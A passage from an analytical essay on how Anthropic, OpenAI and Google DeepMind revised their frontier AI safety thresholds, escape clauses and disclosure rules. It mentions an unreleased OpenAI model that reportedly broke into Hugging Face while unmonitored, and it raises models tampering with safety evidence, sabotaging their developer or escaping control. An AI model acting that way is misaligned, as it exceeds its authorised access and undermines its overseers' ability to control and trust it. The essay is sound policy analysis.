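In February 2026, Version 3.0 replaced both with a single threshold for AI that can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. The definition no longer mentioned an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reworded the new threshold in April, saying the change was mostly a clarification, and again in July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz noticed that more specific statements had replaced simple ones.

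Under the July wording, Anthropic considers the threshold met if it determines that either of two things is true. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several parts:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research.
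- The rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has observed without such contributions, over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to causes such as more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

The burden of proof differs between these parts of the threshold. AI's role in the doubling only has to be plausible, so pointing to other possible causes isn't enough to block a determination. But Anthropic must conclude that it observes or expects a doubling, and if the evidence on that is unclear, it doesn't have to treat the threshold as crossed. In 2025, by contrast, unclear evidence about biology led to stronger safeguards.

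The word "double" is also easy to misread. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows by a factor of nine. Two such years of progress in one year would multiply effective compute by $9 \times 9 = 81$. If computing power still triples, algorithmic efficiency has to grow by the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

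The researchers have to speed up by even more than that because they also need computing power to test their ideas, as Ajeya Cotra points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but had no part in its study of Anthropic. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and for good ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra guesses that AI would have to make researchers about ten times as productive to sustain a doubling.

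A company whose researchers feel twice as productive is therefore still far from this threshold. But it could cross the threshold before its models can fully replace a single researcher.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, rated the risk from automated research "very low". METR (2026) reviewed the report's argument in May and found that it did not adequately support that conclusion, partly because it neglected the possibility that AI could speed up research without fully automating it.

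In the August edition, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to AI accelerating its research "by less than a factor of 2", and it now rated the risk "low". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the speedup was significant. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company was less confident than before because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

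METR read an unredacted version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) presents the private text as much less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just under a factor of two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. It still added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but readers could have taken it to mean 1.2. METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's overall verdict that the public report "understates the level of acceleration".

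In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not.

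### How likely it was that progress had doubled

METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's pace came out on the same day. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks with the company's data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Most of the team agreed that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

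Others have reported the uncertainty around that figure differently. METR said that 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate would not surprise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls this range a confidence interval, but METR attached no percentage to it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for a narrower estimate of 1.9, which METR based on a score combining many benchmarks. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include.

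The missing percentage turns out to matter very little. Suppose that METR could be wrong by a given factor equally easily in either direction, so that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The middle of the range is then

$$\sqrt{1.3 \times 3} \approx 1.97$$

which happens to match METR's figure from the private August report. If the range covers 95 percent of the probability, the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is $\ln(3/1.3)/3.92 \approx 0.213$. The chance that the true factor is above 2 is then

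$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln 2 - \ln 1.975}{0.213}\right) \approx 0.48$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability below a point on a standard bell curve. If the range covers only 80 percent, the chance is still about 48 percent. A wider or narrower range hardly changes the answer when the estimate sits almost exactly on the threshold.

The estimate itself is much less settled. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. To explain the difference, Bot Mutiny suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. In a forum comment, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) proposes that Anthropic's Mythos models brought a one-time jump and that the trend otherwise runs at 1.63 times its earlier slope. Mowshowitz recalls that Anthropic, in documents published with recent models, estimated at least 1.5 for Claude Opus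 5.5 and about 1.7 for a Haiku model.

As a simplification, the next table gives each of these estimates the same standard deviation, 0.213. It shows what each burden of proof would have required. A developer that waits for proof acts once it is 95 percent sure that progress has doubled, while one that wants proof of safety acts unless it is 95 percent sure that progress has not doubled.

| Basis of the estimate | Estimate | Chance above 2 | Act once doubling is proved? | Act unless doubling is ruled out? |
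|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, all developers | 1.4 | just under 5% | No | No |
| Opus 5.5 document | 1.5 | 9% | No | Yes |
| One-time jump and steeper trend | 1.63 | 17% | No | Yes |
| Haiku document | 1.7 | 22% | No | Yes |
| METR's main benchmark analysis | 1.9 | 40% | No | Yes |
| Private August report | 1.97 | 47% | No | Yes |

A company that waits for proof of danger would act only if the estimate reached about 2.8, and none of these do. All but the lowest would lead a company that wants the danger ruled out to act, since its threshold is about 1.4. A dispute over whether the best figure is 1.6 or 1.9 would therefore not affect either company's decision.

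A developer does not have to be especially cautious to act when the chance that progress has doubled, $p$, is 48 percent. Acting makes sense if $p$ times the harm of wrongly waiting is greater than $1-p$ times the harm of wrongly acting. At 48 percent, wrongly waiting has to be more than about 1.1 times as harmful as wrongly acting. At 9 percent, it has to be more than about ten times as harmful. A developer that considers a missed threshold much worse than a false alarm should therefore have acted on the earlier estimates.

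Whether the pace of progress has doubled also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with an average from before October 2025, while Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with what would have happened without AI's help. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old rate, and twice the old rate would be only 1.67 times the pace without AI. On this stricter reading, the observed pace would have to reach 2.4 times the old rate, and the chance that it had done so falls to between 18 and 28 percent.

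Cotra read the same policy and assessment and concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold. Someone who applied the stricter comparison could have reached the opposite conclusion without disputing any of METR's numbers. A developer should therefore work through an example of applying its own definition before the result matters, including what to subtract for causes other than AI.

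METR could share its main conclusions with the public, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason to keep the evidence private, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the conclusions. If outsiders treated redacted evidence the way the whaling procedure treats a missing survey, they would have to assume that Anthropic had crossed the threshold until Anthropic showed that it hadn't.

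### A determination based on expected progress

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it had to tell investors about its risks. Zinner compared successive versions of the filing. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

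On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. It also considered the model far from able to replace its researchers.

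These statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on acceleration that it expects. This provision makes sense because a benchmark score appears only after a company has trained the model, and the research behind the model is older still. By the time several models have confirmed a faster trend, the company may have been working at the faster pace for most of a year. Fishery managers face a similar delay if they wait for a fish count to confirm that last year's catch was too large.

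The expectation was reasonable given the published evidence. METR's estimate was already close to two, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. The benchmark estimate had also risen with newer models, from about 1.7 to 1.9, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but the redactions kept it from describing them. A company under pressure could also forecast a slowdown and decide that the threshold no longer applies. Anthropic could make its determination more useful by publishing the range it expects for next year's pace and the result that would lead it to withdraw the determination.

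### What the determination required

Anthropic had few new duties after announcing that the pace of AI progress had doubled. Its policy lists what it plans to do at the threshold: explore ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment, and find jailbreaks better than its bug bounty hunters can. It also plans to publish the results in its Risk Reports, with outside review. According to a note, the list only summarises commitments made elsewhere.

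By 19 October, three weeks before the determination, Anthropic had finished or retired its dated goals for most of this work. The main one still open was the record-keeping system, due on 1 January 2027. The determination did not bring that date forward or restrict what models could do before the system was ready.

The demanding measures are in another column, which lists Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. Under these recommendations, a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even state-backed thieves and malicious insiders, including its own chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause one by themselves, allowing for the possibility that they have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unless other developers do too,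 but it promises to delay development under some conditions if it has a clear lead over its competitors.

Even the policy's firmest requirement for outside review may not have applied. Anthropic must obtain a full review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model it concludes has crossed the threshold. As of 10 November, Anthropic had concluded that it met the threshold as a company, but not that any particular model did. It told investors it was still "evaluating the implications".

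## Revising a threshold and checking the revision for drift

A company that has just reached its own threshold has an obvious reason to rewrite it. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a daily news briefing, Anthropic warned investors in early November 2026 that it was close to the automated R&D threshold and might rewrite the policy. It could have good reasons, since the threshold had proved hard to define. But readers of the next version will need some way to tell whether Anthropic changed the rule because it learned something or only because the old rule was inconvenient.

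Mowshowitz takes AI companies' thresholds seriously but no longer literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the result. If a model is obviously risky but below the threshold, he expects the company to treat it as having crossed. He would still like companies to honour thresholds that now look mistaken, even when that has drawbacks, because people who are rushing to release a model will find reasons why a threshold shouldn't count. But he doesn't want to forbid companies from loosening thresholds, since a company that could never relax a rule would have to avoid writing strict ones. He is right, so loosening a threshold does not by itself show drift.

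### Five tests for a revision

The tests below are a synthesis of the experience of both fields, not an established checklist.

1. Did the company cite evidence, about risk or about how the rule had worked, that it lacked when it wrote the rule? An argument it could have made at the start doesn't count.
2. Did it propose the change before a model came near the threshold, and before any decision depended on the rule?
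3. Does the new rule serve the original aim better than the old one did?
4. Would equally strong evidence in the other direction have led the company to tighten the rule?
5. Did the company put anything in place of what it removed?

The result of the third test depends on which aim a reader uses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". In version 3.4, Anthropic aims for the benefits of its models to exceed their costs. A company with the second aim can accept a bigger risk if it expects bigger benefits. A reader who judged each revision by the newest aim would therefore approve changes that fail under the older one.

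Nobody can observe the answer to the fourth test directly, so the best substitute is to look for cases where similar evidence did lead the company to tighten something.

A revision that fails one test is not necessarily drift. The worst combination of failures is loosening a threshold with no new evidence and no replacement. Bad timing matters much more when a company loosens a threshold than when it tightens one, because it gains little from adding a restriction while a release is pending.

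### What Anthropic changed and why

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. The changelog in version 3.4 covers all eight, but for the largest, the February 2026 rewrite, it only links to a separate announcement. The table lists the changes that most affected the policy's limits and oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
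|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Self-replication becomes a checkpoint for more testing, not a trigger for ASL-3 | At the levels first chosen, it would not call for ASL-3 safeguards |
| October 2024 | Regular tests every six months instead of three | The short interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
| October 2024 | A general case for safety replaces fixed tests and a sixfold margin | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious; nobody could predict the margin reliably |
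| October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Progress could outrun the company's ability to assess risks |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Capabilities do not come in discrete levels |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Misuse is likelier through a jailbreak than a theft, and few employees could steal a model |
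| February 2026 | Some of the company's own commitments become recommendations to the industry | Unclear thresholds, slow governments, and safeguards that one company may be unable to achieve |
| April 2026 | The Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None given |
| May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To "better track the threat model of concern" |
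| July 2026 | New wording for the automated R&D threshold | To capture the start of dramatic acceleration, not steady progress |
| July 2026 | Unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Some material is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company |
| July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | None given; its previous report already did this |

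The next table applies the five tests to most of these changes. Many of the answers are judgements that a reasonable reader could dispute.

| Change | New evidence? | Early enough? | Serves the original aim? | Symmetrical? | Replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication checkpoint | A revised judgement, no data | Unclear | Probably | Yes, the same update added a threshold | More tests, faster preparation |
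| Six-month tests | Yes, from using the rule | No, after a missed deadline | Probably | Doubtful | The compute trigger stayed |
| End of fixed tests and margin | Yes, from using the rule | No, after a shortfall | Unclear | Doubtful | A written case for safety |
| Next level's tests | No | No, two months before ASL-3 | Doubtful | Unclear | A weaker promise |
| Insiders | No | No, the same month as ASL-3 | Disputed | Unclear | None |
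| February 2026 rewrite | Yes, but not about lower risk | No | No, the aim changed | Doubtful | Risk Reports and public goals |
| Novel weapons | None cited | Doubtful | Partly | Partly | A lower bar for damage |
| Automated R&D wording | None about risk | No | Disputed | Unclear | None |
| New AI research threshold | A forecast | Yes | Yes | A tightening | Nothing removed |
| The Trust's review powers | None cited | Yes | Yes | A tightening | Nothing removed |

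### The changes of October 2024

Anthropic's first revision comes closest to being an example of learning. If a model reached the self-replication checkpoint, Anthropic would still run more tests and speed up its work on safeguards. The longer testing interval also loosened the policy less than it seems to, because a fourfold increase in effective compute still required new tests, even if six months had not passed.

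Anthropic's handling of its own shortfalls is less reassuring. It listed four shortfalls in its review of the policy's first year. Besides the late tests, the missing techniques and the neglected sixfold margin, it had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy, though it thought the text was ambiguous about whether it had to. Anthropic responded to three of these by changing the policy's text. For the missing techniques, it relied on changing its practice, by tracking such gaps.

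Each response is defensible. The new autonomy tests were probably better than the placeholders they replaced, and a margin that nobody can measure doesn't protect anyone. But a company that treats most of its shortfalls as reasons to change the rule will end up with a rule that describes whatever it already does. Anthropic concluded from the year that its policies needed more flexibility and that it had to track compliance better. A reader applying the symmetry test would want to see a shortfall that led to a stricter rule.

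### Two changes before ASL-3

Anthropic's decision to replace its promise to define the next level's tests in advance fails the evidence test. The company could have argued in 2023, without two more years of experience, that abilities might not arrive in neat groups. The new promise, to reconsider the whole list of thresholds at each upgrade, is also easier to keep, because the company can reconsider the list and leave it unchanged.

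The widened insider exclusion is the strongest candidate for drift in the record. The security standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude any insider who is either sophisticated or state-compromised.

Anthropic argues that a jailbreak is more likely than a theft to give many people an unguarded model, but an employee who stole the weights and published them would give one to everyone at once. Few employees could do this, which lowers the probability of such a theft but not the harm it would cause. Anthropic may well have thought the probability was low enough, but it published no estimate and added nothing to compensate for the exclusion.

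In the company's defence, its current policy recommends protection against malicious insiders at the automated R&D threshold, which fits its claim that the right level of security depends on what a model can do. But the recommendation also means the company thought insiders were a serious enough threat to plan for, so the case for excluding them in 2025 depends heavily on the unpublished estimate.

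### The rewrite of February 2026

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic's old policy presented some of what are now industry recommendations as the company's own commitments. Anthropic kept other commitments and still promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

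Anthropic's evidence for the rewrite was about governments, competitors and what one company could achieve. None of it suggested that the models were less dangerous than the company had thought, so by the definition of drift used here, it doesn't explain the loosening. But the change wasn't gradual, and Anthropic made it openly, so people can at least argue about the new aim. The company wrote that it could instead have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would have had much more trouble noticing that change.

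Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two AI research thresholds, though a crossing had become hard to rule out, and the rewrite removed that threshold two weeks later. But at least one person at the company had been pushing for the new approach for about a year. Outsiders usually see only the publication date, which can make a change look more hurried than it was.

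The rewrite also included a change that its announcement didn't mention. The weapons thresholds in version 2.2, as METR quotes it, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers only the first two. There may be a good reason, since nuclear material is hard to get with or without an AI model's advice. But if a company doesn't explain a change, readers have no evidence or argument to test.

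### One threshold that moved in two directions

The threshold for novel weapons shows why calling a revision "looser" or "stricter" can be too simple. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model crossed it if the model could "significantly help" a group such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, and if the weapon could cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

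Since May 2026, a model has met the threshold only if it can substitute for scarce human expertise. The policy describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. But the weapon now only has to threaten damage comparable to that of COVID-19.

A model that could replace a specialist on a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one. The new threshold would not cover a model that made existing specialists much faster without replacing any of them, though such a model might have crossed the old one. Mowshowitz considers expert replacement a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario.

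Anthropic cited no evidence for the change, which it made when the answer was already uncertain. The Risk Report it published in August covered models up to 15 July, seven weeks after the revision. An article on the trading site Webull says the company did not go as far as saying that its models could replace the scarce expertise. Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low but stressed that this rating was very uncertain.

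When a developer revises a threshold, it can apply the old and new definitions to the same models and publish both results, so that readers can see whether those models would have crossed the old threshold. The developer has to defend any difference between the results. If there is none, the revision has not yet changed which models cross the threshold.

The automated R&D threshold raises the same issue more sharply. The July wording added a comparison with the fastest progress Anthropic had seen before AI contributed much. It also required further acceleration to be "likely", whereas the April wording said only that the trend "could" lead to it. Both edits made the threshold harder to meet. Anthropic was considering a case where AI speeds up research but other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It decided this case shouldn't count, because the pace might simply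 continue.

The new wording took effect on 8 July. METR later found it plausible that the models Anthropic had a week after that date were already past the threshold. Judged by timing alone, this is the kind of revision that should worry people most, but in November Anthropic determined that it had met the harder version too. If the July edit was meant to avoid that outcome, it didn't work for long, and it seems at least as likely that Anthropic was honestly struggling with a difficult definition.

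### What became stricter

Anthropic also tightened its policy, mainly in what it has to disclose and who can review its work. In March 2026, it published a new procedure that gave employees more ways to report possible violations and let them raise questions informally. The Trust gained its review powers a month later, although Mowshowitz noted that it had not requested a review of the August report. The Risk Reports are also a substantial addition. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of them but changed his mind after reading the August edition, which revealed several problems that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. It also includes Anthropic's own account of how the policy had changed since the previous report.

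The rules on disclosure have therefore become mostly stricter, with exceptions such as the narrower circulation of unredacted reports, but the rules on what Anthropic must do before it trains or releases a model have become mostly looser. Even some of the earlier additions were weakened. The thresholds added in 2024 and 2025 came with required safeguards, but the rewrite reduced the most demanding of these safeguards to recommendations.

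Better disclosure makes drift easier to see but doesn't prevent it. Much of the criticism of Anthropic relies on documents that the company chose to publish.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. In the second version, as quoted by METR, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

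The 2025 revision removed persuasion from the list of risks that OpenAI tracks under the framework. The company said it would handle persuasion through its other policies, but these set no capability threshold for it. Google DeepMind did the opposite that September, adding harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. Both companies could read much the same public research, so they probably disagreed about which document should cover the problem, or how severe a harm has to be to count, and new evidence does little to settle either question.

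In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again after an accident during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company had also found that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might have reached the Critical level for hacking.

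It also required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs. Classifiers check every token, or fragment of text, that a model produces and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power required. OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold.

The new monitoring easily passes the evidence test, and its cost makes it more convincing than a promise to be careful, though it came only after a break-in that monitoring might have caught. OpenAI was also rewriting its thresholds while a model might have been past one of them. If a new version raises the Critical level for hacking, readers should judge that change separately, because the evidence for monitoring doesn't support a higher threshold.

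### How honest revisions add up to drift

A limit can drift even if the evidence supports every change to it. Suppose a policy sets a numerical limit, where a higher number is looser, and the company reviews it ten times. In five reviews, the evidence favours raising the limit by a factor of 1.1, and in the other five it favours lowering it by the same factor. A company that followed the evidence every time would end up with its original limit.

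Now suppose that it adopts four of the five loosenings but only two of the five tightenings. The limit changes by a factor of

$$\frac{1.1^4}{1.1^2} = 1.1^2 = 1.21$$

so it ends up 21 percent looser. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism needs no dishonesty. If the same pattern continued, the limit would double after about 36 reviews, which is three years of monthly reviews.

People can demand more evidence for tightening a rule than for loosening it without noticing. Staff run into an overly strict rule every week, so they collect evidence against it and propose a change. But a rule that is too loose may cause no visible trouble until something goes wrong, as it did at OpenAI. Tightening also takes money and engineering time, so a careful manager may sincerely want one more study first, yet see no need for one before dropping a test that everyone considers useless.

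Checking the six adopted changes one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each had evidence behind it. Counting the loosenings wouldn't help much either, because if loosenings and tightenings were equally likely, at least four of six changes would be loosenings about 34 percent of the time.

A longer record is more informative, especially if it includes the proposals the company rejected. After forty reviews at the same rates, the changelog would show 16 loosenings and 8 tightenings. An imbalance at least that large would happen by chance about 8 percent of the time. If readers could also see that the company had considered 20 proposals of each kind, that probability would fall to about 1 percent. So a company that wants people to trust its revisions should also publish the changes it rejected, with its reasons.

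A company should compare each new version of a threshold with the original as well as with the version it replaces. A policy could cap total loosening at, say, 20 percent. If a change would exceed the cap, the company would have to justify the total change from the original, not just the latest revision. Few capability thresholds are single numbers, but a company could still apply the original definition to each new model and report when it gives a different result from the current one.

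A threshold can also loosen while its wording stays the same. Fisheries scientists call a similar problem shifting baselines, in which each generation treats the fish stocks it first saw as normal. Suppose a threshold requires stronger safeguards when a model helps people 50 percent more than the tools they already have, and each new model is 20 percent more helpful than the last. If "the tools they already have" includes the previous model, no release ever crosses the threshold, even though after five releases people have $1.2^5 \approx 2.5$ times as much help as they started with. If the baseline had stayed fixed at the tools people had before the first release, the third model would have crossed the threshold.

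The three companies have partly guarded against this. According to METR, OpenAI's High level for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Its threshold for existing weapons, which led to ASL-3, has no stated baseline, so the company could add one.

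### What a changelog cannot prove

A company's practice can loosen without any change to its written policy, and a changelog won't reveal this. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report. For eleven months, the company had left its biological weapons filters off for conversations with contractors, although its policy required such safeguards throughout. According to Webull, Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that there might be similar gaps elsewhere.

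A changelog also cannot show why people made a change. Anthropic may have excluded insiders because it had thought harder about how a biological attack would happen, or because it could not meet the stricter standard in time to release Claude Opus 4. The footnote and the published reason would be the same in either case.

A plausible reason is therefore very weak evidence of a good motive. Suppose a reader starts at even odds on whether a loosening came from honest analysis or from commercial pressure. Suppose also that an honest company would publish a plausible reason 95 percent of the time, and a company under pressure would do so 90 percent of the time. Reading the reason should then raise the reader's confidence in the company's honesty from 50 percent to only 51 percent.

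A company's sacrifices are better evidence. If an honest company would delay a valuable release over a safety concern 60 percent of the time, and a company that had yielded to pressure would do so 20 percent of the time, a delay should raise the same reader's confidence in the company's honesty to 75 percent. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 is one such sacrifice, and Johnson reports that the company also urged federal pauses in AI training. The true figure may be lower, because a company about to sell shares can benefit from looking careful. A delay in November 2026 is also weak evidence of why the company changed a footnote in May 2025.

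## Making exceptions when competitors do not follow

A developer that holds back a dangerous model bears all the losses from the delay but removes only its own share of the risk. Economists call this a collective action problem. Developers might be better off if they all held back, but each does better by going ahead with its model, whatever the others do.

Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and each could halve its chance by spending $2 billion on safeguards. These numbers are invented.

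| Developers with the safeguards | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | $1 - 0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%$ |
| One | $1 - 0.98^4 \times 0.99 \approx 8.7\%$ |
| All five | $1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$ |

If each of the five developers would pay $1 billion to lower the total by one percentage point, a developer that acts alone spends $2 billion for a benefit worth $0.9 billion. If all five act, each spends the same $2 billion and gets a benefit worth $4.7 billion.

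In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic goes further and argues that acting alone could make things worse. If a careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In the example, if one developer stopped completely, the total risk would still rise if the chance for each of the other four went from 2 percent to more than about 2.5 percent. Nobody has measured how competitors respond to a pause, so both sides of this argument are guessing. Anthropic wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

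The argument for making an exception is strongest when the commitment requires a long pause. A safeguard that takes little time or money doesn't put a developer far behind. Anthropic has run its biological weapons classifiers since May 2025 and is still one of the leading developers.

### How the escape clause widened

According to GovAI, Anthropic's original 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The example was a situation in which a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to avert it.

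METR's proposal from the same month allowed a broader exception but made it embarrassing to use. A developer could keep scaling if it believed the risks from others were unacceptably high and it had tried every other way of preventing them. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own scaling was no longer safe.

In October 2024 Anthropic broadened its clause. It might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" protection. The other developer no longer had to be malicious, so ordinary competition could trigger the clause. In return, Anthropic promised to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. GovAI points out that this clause, in a footnote, made all the company's commitments conditional in principle.

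Anthropic never invoked the clause. In the February 2026 rewrite, it removed the wording that implied it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

GovAI describes the result as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors had weaker ones, whereas under the new policy it starts with weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. If a competitor is careless, Anthropic could end up with the same safeguards under either policy. But under the old one, it had to visibly lower its safeguards, and critics could have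 asked it to justify doing so.

### The three competitor scenarios

An appendix to the current policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. "Highly capable" here means past the automated R&D threshold.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it has one or loses its lead |
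| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is significantly better, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

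Neither promise to delay covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. That is also when competition puts the most pressure on a developer to hurry.

The evidence requirements widen the gap. Anthropic has to delay only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors, and it admits that it will often lack the information. Suppose it has four relevant competitors, and each is independently 80 percent likely both to have good safeguards and to be able to prove it. The chance that all four do is $0.8^4$, or about 41 percent. Otherwise Anthropic may go ahead, even if all four are careful but one can't prove it.

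The first promise also ends if a competitor catches up. Anthropic then no longer has to delay, even though its own model is just as dangerous as before.

Anthropic says the appendix doesn't stop it from pausing in other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so. If it believes the industry-wide risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, its Risk Report must compare its safeguards with its competitors', describe the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

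### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI still has an escape clause of the older kind. In April 2025 it said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, find that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

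This is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 clause because it applies only after a release and limits the exceptions OpenAI can make. It still drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025).

One weakness is that the limit depends on the least careful company. If a competitor has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still be more protective than that competitor. Another weakness is that the test for overall risk is applied to one company at a time. In the example above, suppose all five developers have the safeguards and one then removes them. The total risk rises from 4.9 to 5.9 percent, which the company might reasonably call a small change. If all five reason this way, the total goes back to 9.6 percent.

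But the clause makes sense for some dangers. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a competitor's model, a filter on OpenAI's model protects hardly anyone. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model that might sabotage its developer or escape its control. A second uncontrolled model adds to the danger from the first, so a developer isn't justified in being careless because a competitor is.

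### Whether the pause promise was worth keeping

Anthropic's defenders argue that a promise nobody expects to keep is misleading, and that withdrawing it is more honest. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, considers the highest security standards impossible to meet at present. A company bound to meet them would have had to pause, perhaps for years, while others continued. Defenders also think it was better to revise the policy openly in advance than to abandon it when it first hurt the company.

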